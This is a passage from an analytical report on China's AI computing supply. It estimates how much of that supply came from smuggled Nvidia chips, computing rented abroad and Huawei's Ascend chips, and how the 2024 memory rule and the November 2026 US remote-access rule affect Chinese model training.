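His allowance for underreporting is also doubtful, because any computing that DeepSeek hid is more likely to have gone into experiments than into V3's final run. Removing the allowance could lower the pool to about 85,000 H100e. But he may have added too little for research, at only about 50 million hours beyond the production runs and their overheads. Final runs take a small share of research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

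A more basic problem is that Corvino estimates how much training labs do. A lab without enough chips trains less, so a low figure could mean either low demand or a severe shortage. China bought about 116,000 H800s, which would make up 91% of his pool before counting any smuggled chips. The conclusion that training is short of chips depends on his judgement that labs would train more if they had better chips, not on his numbers alone.

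Corvino's estimate of inference demand uses inconsistent throughput figures, which could change the total. He estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e. For business customers he uses 0.8 million. Smaller models for casual users could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's reported rate for V3 and R1 on H800s works out at 6.7 million an hour. At that rate, Chinese business customers would need about 6,000 H100e instead of the 50,000 he allots them, which would strengthen his view that inference is well supplied.

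His total of 2.8 million H100e for all of China's chips matches ChinaTalk's separate count of the supply, but the match is weak support because his total depends heavily on a guess. He divides the roughly 558,000 H100e needed for training and inference by 20%, the share of the country's stock he guesses is working at any moment. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

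Growth in demand makes the two views easier to reconcile. Corvino notes that worldwide use of AI, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. If the H20s are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s for inference, they could meet about four times the demand he estimates, which is 431,000 H100s, but with fivefold annual growth demand would catch up in roughly 11 months. If they are equivalent to only 224,000, they could not meet even the original demand without other chips. The true figure lies between the two and depends on how many users share each chip and how long their conversations are.

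When inference capacity runs short, a company can move H800s from training to inference to keep its customers. Moving H20s from inference to training works poorly, because it takes seven to nine of them to replace one H800. Spare H20s can still help with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but they do little for a lab whose next pretraining run is too large for its H800s.

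## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

A lab that outgrew its H800s after October 2023 could not legally import more chips of that quality. It could still buy chips that smugglers had brought into China, or rent chips in data centres abroad, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. Neither supply appears in Nvidia's figures for sales to China, so every estimate of their size is indirect.

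### Three estimates of smuggling

Smuggling started small, when Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800 and had little reason to pay smugglers for an H100. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the policy research institute IAPS, found that smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent" but might grow.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the first of the three estimates, which covers 2024, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) put the median at about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI later reused its ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, give about 118,000 chips.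 Sales per seller are by far the more uncertain input.

The evidence on chip smuggling comes mostly from journalists. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets and describes single orders worth $103 million and $120 million.

ChinaTalk added the CNAS figure for 2024 to the median from its own simulation for 2025, which was 312,000 H100e, and got a total of 452,000. It counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s. With that mix, the CNAS figure is about 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total falls to about 415,000.

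Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege went missing, about 282,000 H100e. It then subtracts for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and scales the result up for undiscovered smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it updates the CNAS estimate, which multiplies the number of sellers by their sales, and gets about 700,000.

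Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint of the two figures even though Epoch AI gives the lower one more weight. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

| Estimate | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total through 2025 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips, or about 103,000 H100e | – | – |
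| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells. One B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

The weakest input on the export side is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100e of the allegedly smuggled chips reached China, the true total would be 600,000 H100e at a discovery rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%.

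The three estimates are also less independent than they look. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS one, Epoch AI's uses the CNAS ranges for sellers, and all three depend on many of the same news stories, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

### What the prosecutions confirm

The main US prosecutions in Epoch AI's list cover chips with the computing power of about 144,500 Nvidia H100s (H100 equivalents, or H100e). One case accounts for 98% of that total: the US Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. The Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor cases together add only about 3,500 H100e.

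In the Supermicro case, prosecutors gave an explicit figure only for the servers they say reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. They also allege that most of the remaining servers went there. If the $510 million of servers held the same mix of chips as the rest, they amount to about 29,000 H100 equivalents. Adding the smaller cases in full brings the total to 32,000, or 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

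The prosecutions prove that smuggling happened on a large scale, but they support estimates of its size only loosely. The Supermicro case alone raised the median for 2025 in ChinaTalk's simulation by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents, and the figure could easily change again.

The largest allegation outside the US courts concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for would amount to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

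Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Supermicro case's average of about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may come from errors in the records or from servers without AI chips. But it covers only one country, and it makes a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

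Quartz reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, contradicted him, and the evidence since then favours Kessler.

### When the smuggled chips arrived

Epoch AI estimates that about three-quarters of the smuggled computing power arrived in 2025. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 gave companies another reason to buy illegally. Smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips over the next three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI, which converts this to about 44,000 H100e.

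Most smuggled chips therefore arrived too late for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Grunewald estimates that developing a model takes 6 to 18 months, so chips installed in mid-2025 would contribute to models released between about the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. Smuggled chips could still relieve a shortage in 2025 if a lab used them for inference or small experiments.

Much less is known about the buyers. According to Epoch AI, the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Purchases this small can support academic research but not the training of a leading model. Frontier labs therefore can't be assumed to hold all 660,000 H100e.

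### Why the rules allowed renting

US export law controls the delivery of goods, software and technology, but a customer who runs a program on a distant computer receives none of the hardware. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 did not change that interpretation.

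The rules therefore treated owning chips and renting them very differently. The 2023 licence requirement also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026), so a Chinese lab could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian or American company owned the data centre and the chips, the lab could generally rent them, unless the lab was on a sanctions list or planned a prohibited use.

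Some Chinese companies may also have owned chips abroad. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips almost everywhere. Quartz (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries then acquired Blackwell chips without the licences they still needed. BIS restated the licence requirement on 31 May 2026. Published estimates of "remote" computing may therefore include some chips that Chinese companies controlled directly.

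### How much computing Chinese companies rented

There is no official count of how much computing Chinese firms rent abroad. In January 2024 the US government proposed to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but it never put the rule into force. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

ChinaTalk instead added up known projects, including a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and sites in Southeast Asia linked to Tencent and Alibaba. It gave each a range and allowed for unreported projects. The median was 1,026,000 H100e, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

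King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range. For the upper limit, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to America's leading labs, among others, which leaves about 9 million. This is the total that anyone could rent, so it is weak evidence of how much Chinese companies did rent. Her lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

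Other estimates are similar. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms is overseas. They also report an IFP projection of about one million H100e at the end of 2026, rising to 2.8 million a year later if nothing changed. ChinaTalk's estimate reaches one million some months earlier, a small difference given the ranges.

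All of these figures describe 2026, or the end of 2025 at the earliest. Southeast Asian projects with leading-edge chips contribute the most to ChinaTalk's total, and Nvidia did not ship Blackwells in large quantities until 2025. Chinese companies had been renting computing abroad since the first controls, but a lab would probably have found much less available in 2023.

### Training from a distance

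Several pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese companies used at least some of their rented chips' time for training or research, rather than only to serve users outside China. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan 2026, Associated Press) reports that some companies rented remote computing specifically to train models. The delays that Tencent and Moonshot forecast under the November 2026 rule also make sense only if they used the chips for training or research. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026) describes an official review of overseas renting that followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and links that model to such renting.

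This is good evidence for 2026 but weaker evidence for earlier years. It does not show which of their models from 2023 to 2025 Chinese labs trained abroad, or what fraction of the rented chips they used for training.

ChinaTalk doubts that the overseas chips were much use for large training runs, arguing that latency, the delay before data arrives, probably rules them out. A ChinaTalk reader replied that latency should not be a barrier to training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

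Distance is a small obstacle to training a model abroad if the whole run takes place at one site, because the constant traffic in training is between chips in the same building. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Johor, and light in a fibre covers that distance and back in about 45 milliseconds. DeepSeek's V3 took about 20 seconds for each training step, so an engineer in Beijing would hardly notice the delay. Moving the data is manageable too. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fill about 60 TB at four bytes each, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send that in 13 hours.

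ChinaTalk's doubt makes more sense for a single training run split between China and Malaysia. The two sites would have to combine their corrections to the model at each step. For 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, the corrections would total 1.3 TB. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take 107 seconds, over five times as long as the step itself. Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle here than latency, and a lab can reduce the amount of data it sends by combining the corrections less often. Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites, as the StreamRL experiments showed.

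Chinese data rules matter most for user data. A lab can pretrain a model abroad on public web text without exporting anyone's conversations. It would be harder to then improve the model abroad using records from a Chinese chatbot or video app, so the lab may have had to do that stage in China.

### Which supply could host a large run

The national totals do not show how many chips any one lab could use together for months, but individual orders and sites give some idea. The table assumes, as before, that the chips run for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, and it treats the smuggled chips as H100s.

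| Chips in one place | H100e | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary smuggled order | 300 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 0.25 times |
| The $120 million smuggled order | 2,400 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 times |
| Average site in a planned group of Chinese data centres | 3,200 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times |
| Chips for a planned Malaysian site to serve ByteDance | about 27,000 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 22 times |

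The first row uses a seller's statement to the New York Times, cited by Epoch AI, that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The third row is an average per data centre, based on a Quartz report that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. It is unclear how many of those chips arrived. The last row converts a proposed $480 million loan, described by Kok and colleagues, using the average price in the Supermicro case.

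One big smuggled order was thus enough for a run the size of V3, and a determined buyer could have combined several. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair them. This seems more like an added expense than a barrier. If one chip in ten failed each year, a lab would need spares for only about 2.5% of its chips during a 90-day run, although each failure could also interrupt the run.

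Rented sites were the more promising place for a very large training run because their owners could buy the newest chips in bulk, with the maker's support, and connect them properly from the start. The Malaysian site alone could have hosted a run about as large as a company could manage with a quarter of all the H800s sold to China, though that is still only about 15% of the size of Grok 4's run. But a lab that rented did not own the chips and could lose access to them at any time.

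### How much time the two supplies bought

The formula for when training runs outgrow a stock of chips can give a rough upper limit on the extra delay. The calculation starts with the 217,000 H100e of A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally, and excludes H20s because they are poor at pretraining. The table shows how many months later labs would reach their ceiling if they shared every additional chip in the same proportions and used it equally well.

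| Stock | H100e | Extra time at 4.8-fold annual growth | Extra time at 2.9-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal A100s, A800s and H800s | 217,000 | – | – |
| With smuggled chips, Epoch AI's lower limit | 507,000 | 6 months | 10 months |
| With smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 877,000 | 11 months | 16 months |
| With smuggled chips (median) and ChinaTalk's rented computing | 1,903,000 | 17 months | 24 months |

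The real gains must have been smaller, because many smuggled chips went to buyers other than frontier labs, some rented chips were used to serve users or recommend videos, and most of both supplies appeared only in 2025 or later. If a third of the additional chips in the last row were available for frontier training, the extra time would be about 10 to 14 months. That is still about as long as the year in which the A800 and H800 were legal, and it may help explain why the ban on those chips had so little visible effect by mid-2025.

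### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of computing rented abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in China. BIS aimed the rule at the training of advanced models and exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. It will judge licence applications case by case.

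Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, which could complete a training run about 60% as large as V3's in 90 days. The rule therefore restricts even training runs that were modest by 2024.

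Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

Suppliers and lenders reacted before the rule could have affected any training run. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, and that bankers paused work on the loan for the ByteDance site. Alibaba warned on the day the rule took effect that it might scale back its data-centre plans.

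The pace of model releases in 2027 should show how much training had depended on rented chips. Releases should slow if labs had been training on those chips, with start-ups suffering before the large companies, but should barely change if the chips mostly served foreign users. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Moonshot and MiniMax to be the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their domestic rivals.

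Moonshot forecast that losing all its overseas computing would at least double the time between its major releases, which implies heavy dependence. If development time is inversely proportional to computing power, at least half of the computing Moonshot used for development was abroad, well above the 30% average for Chinese firms. However, Moonshot had an interest in making the rule look harmful. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reports that American AI companies are themselves clamping down on Chinese labs, which could also cause a slowdown in 2027.

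## Chinese-made chips and the December 2024 memory rule

Smuggled and rented chips were still mostly Nvidia's. Labs could instead buy from Chinese designers, especially Huawei, whose Ascend chips were the strongest. But until the end of 2025, even the Ascends relied heavily on processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled before American controls cut off the supply.

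### What a substitute for Nvidia needs

The die is the single piece of silicon in an AI chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's dies, but American rules bar it from making advanced AI dies for Chinese companies. The main Chinese alternative is SMIC, which cannot buy the best lithography machines. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis by McGuire, reports that SMIC was still using 7 nm manufacturing, a generation Nvidia last used for the A100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm dies worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

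Large dies are the hardest to make, because the share without a defect falls exponentially with area. In an example from a 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI, 70% of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same rate of defects, the share for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would be:

0.7^(665/137) ≈ 18%

For dies of about 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for its next chip, the Ascend 950, it would be 35%.

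High-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had shipped very little of it by September 2025. Packaging, which joins the dies to the memory, was less of a problem because Chinese firms had assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. But a failed package wastes good dies and memory, and Epoch AI assumes that one in five Ascend packages fails.

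Chinese chips also need software that turns a lab's code into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, had a lead of more than ten years over Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their training code to CANN.

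### How many chips China made

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one die and the 910C has two. The 910C is rated at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 76% of the H100's speed, and reads its 128 GB of memory almost as fast as the H100 reads its own. In DeepSeek's tests, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman. ChinaTalk uses rated figures in its count of Chinese-made chips and takes the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

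| Maker and chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

Huawei accounts for 77% of the computing power. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 560,000 to 1.1 million H100 equivalents. If every Huawei 910C were worth 0.6 of an H100, as in DeepSeek's tests, the total would fall to about 795,000.

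Estimates of Huawei's yearly output differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is about the same. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire attributes a similarly low estimate for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, which published *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, but that study's figure of about 300,000 is a forecast for 2026, not 2025. The higher figures for 2025 are more convincing because Huawei had the parts to make that many chips.

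### The dies from TSMC

Many of those parts came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It says it followed the rules.

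These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. If half the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Cs, estimates by Patel and colleagues imply that the two years' shipments contained about 2.2 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million to allow for packages that failed. Huawei also used dies made by SMIC, but Patel and colleagues conclude that output would have been much lower without TSMC's. A teardown of the 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

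Chinese-made chips still depended on foreign factories. Much of the computing power they added in 2024 and 2025 came from factories that American controls were supposed to stop Huawei from using.

Patel and colleagues expected memory to run short before dies did. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, by which time SMIC would be able to replace them. SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a year, and it would have capacity for at least 45,000 a month by the end of 2025.

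### A second delay inside the first

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in the few weeks between the memory rule's announcement and the December 2024 compliance deadline. Chinese firms obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers. The US government and the press had signalled the rule for months, so buyers had time to prepare.

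A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 GB, so 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 chips before any losses. That is more than all the Ascends shipped in 2025. If Huawei got 80% of the stacks, as Epoch AI assumes for the stockpile as a whole, they would have lasted about nine months at the rate Huawei used memory in 2025. A rule that took effect immediately could have started the shortage in the spring of 2025 instead of at the end of the year.

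Some memory still reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues report that two companies supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. This appears to exploit the rule's exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, but did not rule out other smuggling.

Epoch AI's method shows how quickly the stockpile shrank:

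| | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile, 13 million stacks | 208 |
| Huawei's share, 80% | 166 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including failed packages | 122 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

The remaining memory was enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI puts the figure at 430,000 after including memory smuggled during 2025, and expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

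Patel and colleagues expected memory to become the limit earlier, by the end of 2025. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI subtracts only the chips made in late 2024, not all those made that year. If all 507,000 chips shipped in 2024 used memory from the stockpile, Huawei would have entered 2026 with enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 if it had had memory for every die. By that estimate, the rule reduced Huawei's output by 370,000 chips a year even while the stockpile lasted.

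In trade talks in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese government asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on TSMC's services or lithography machines. This supports the view that memory was the tightest constraint.

Memory therefore ran short roughly 12 to 18 months after the rule. Grunewald estimates that a lab then takes another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on its chips, so most of the effect on models would come between late 2026 and 2028. The memory rule can explain very little of any shortage of training compute that Chinese labs experienced before 2026.

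### What happened in 2026

Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They also forecast that Huawei's total output would fall without smuggled memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, mainly because Huawei found a way to build chips without HBM.

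| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The H100e column applies Epoch AI's conversion method to each row, and its total is slightly below Epoch's median. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory. Huawei designed the chip to process users' questions, a task limited mainly by arithmetic speed. Output of chips with HBM would fall from about 550,000 H100e in 2025 to 490,000 in 2026. The forecast by Patel and colleagues was therefore too pessimistic about Ascend output overall but roughly right about the direction for chips with HBM.

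McGuire noticed that the 950 has lower total processing performance than the 910C, and suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies so that more of them would work. But the 950 supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which DeepSeek used to train V3, and the 910C does not. A lab training at 8 bits could get 1,000 trillion operations a second from a 950, compared with 752 trillion at 16 bits from a 910C.

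Prices suggest that the shortage got worse during 2026. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported large increases in September. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), the price of the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). TrendForce reported that even the older 910C rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The export controls are only part of the reason, because memory was scarce worldwide and Nvidia was also considering putting less of it in a future chip.

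CXMT's progress has been slow. In October 2025 it was sending customers samples of HBM3, an older type, and planned mass production for 2026, according to Digitimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. A year later it was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E, but only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report cited in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

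### Why inference is easier than training

A chip that serves users needs to run one finished model reliably. Engineers can spend weeks adapting the software to that model, and if a server crashes, others take over its users. Training requires more kinds of calculation, including those that adjust the model's parameters. It also requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for months. When one fails, the rest usually stop and the run restarts from its last saved state.

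If each chip in a cluster of 8,192 failed once every five years on average, the cluster would have a failure about every 5.3 hours. If each failure set training back an hour, the lab would lose nearly a fifth of its training time. If unstable software caused each chip to fail once a year instead, the cluster would have a failure every 64 minutes and training would make almost no progress. At that rate, a group of 32 chips serving users would still run for about 11 days between failures.

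Links between chips also matter more in training. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu Team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends. The Ascends' links and memory were slow relative to their arithmetic speed, a serious handicap for this kind of model. The team simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the chips. It also reorganised the traffic between servers and moved experts between chips to even out the load. These and other changes raised the chips' speed from 18.9% to 30% of their peak.

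This was still slow compared with DeepSeek's H800s. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's V3, a model of similar size and design, trained at about 1,540 tokens a second per H800, more than six times as fast. An H800's rated speed is only 2.6 times that of a 910B, the chip Huawei's team used in its simulations. V3's 8-bit arithmetic explains part of the difference, but H100e figures overstate what these Ascends contributed to training the kind of model Chinese labs preferred.

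Huawei has since improved the links between its chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 910Cs at about 400 GB a second in each direction, which is twice the speed of the H800's NVLink, and it links far more chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive with Nvidia in large systems. It cautions that Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips will not connect every pair at full speed, so its performance will depend on software that confines heavy traffic to neighbouring chips.

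Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia's chips after trying to train a model on Huawei's Ascends. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve models on Ascends, and said the chips had been proven in its own operations.

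### Models trained entirely on Chinese chips

Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, from the speech-technology company iFlytek, in January 2024. The table lists larger or better-documented examples.

| Model | Developer | Reported | Parameters | Chips |
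|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 135 billion, all active | 8,192 Ascends |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Huawei chips, number unknown |
| Spark-X2.6 | iFlytek | October 2026 | 293 billion, 30 billion active | Chinese chips, number unknown |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | November 2026 | 285 billion, 17 billion active | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |

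The best evidence from the years before 2026 is Huawei's first model. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens and the chips reached more than 50% of their peak speed. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took:

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is over three times as much computing as V3 used, and would have taken about 80 days if the chips were 910Bs. So by early 2025, Chinese hardware could handle a long run larger than DeepSeek's. Like Llama 3.1 405B, the model uses all its parameters for every token, which puts less strain on the links between chips. The extra computing did not make the model clearly better than DeepSeek's. Huawei also makes both the chips and the software, so few other labs could have solved the problems as easily.

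Details of the later models come mostly from news reports. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the largest, LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan. *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026) relies on iFlytek's own account of Spark-X2.6. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) calls Xing4.1-Preview the largest open model of its kind, although LongCat-2.0 has more than five times as many parameters. At 30% of peak speed, China Telecom's cluster could in 90 days complete a training run about four times the size of V3's.

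Other projects have used Ascend chips only for the later stages of training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning a smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 on 128 Ascend 910C chips for 800 steps, none of them invalid. A Huawei-led team used about 1,000 of the chips to post-train the full 1.6-trillion-parameter version, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Both projects started from a model that DeepSeek had already pretrained.

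Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (June 2026) that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. LongCat-2.0 is the strongest candidate for an exception.

### Can domestic supply end the scarcity?

The best reason to expect this is that China already has most of what it needs. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100s. Once CXMT has converted the production lines, it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its capacity. Software should improve as more labs use Ascends and report the problems they find. Chinese chips can also help with training even if they aren't good at it, because every Ascend that serves users can free an Nvidia chip for a training run. The 950PR shows that Huawei can make useful inference chips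 without using scarce memory.

Memory is the weak point in this argument. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on high-bandwidth memory made in China, its output would reach only about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. McGuire, who opposes loosening the controls, deliberately used generous assumptions for Huawei, including production of 4 million chips in 2027. He still found that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

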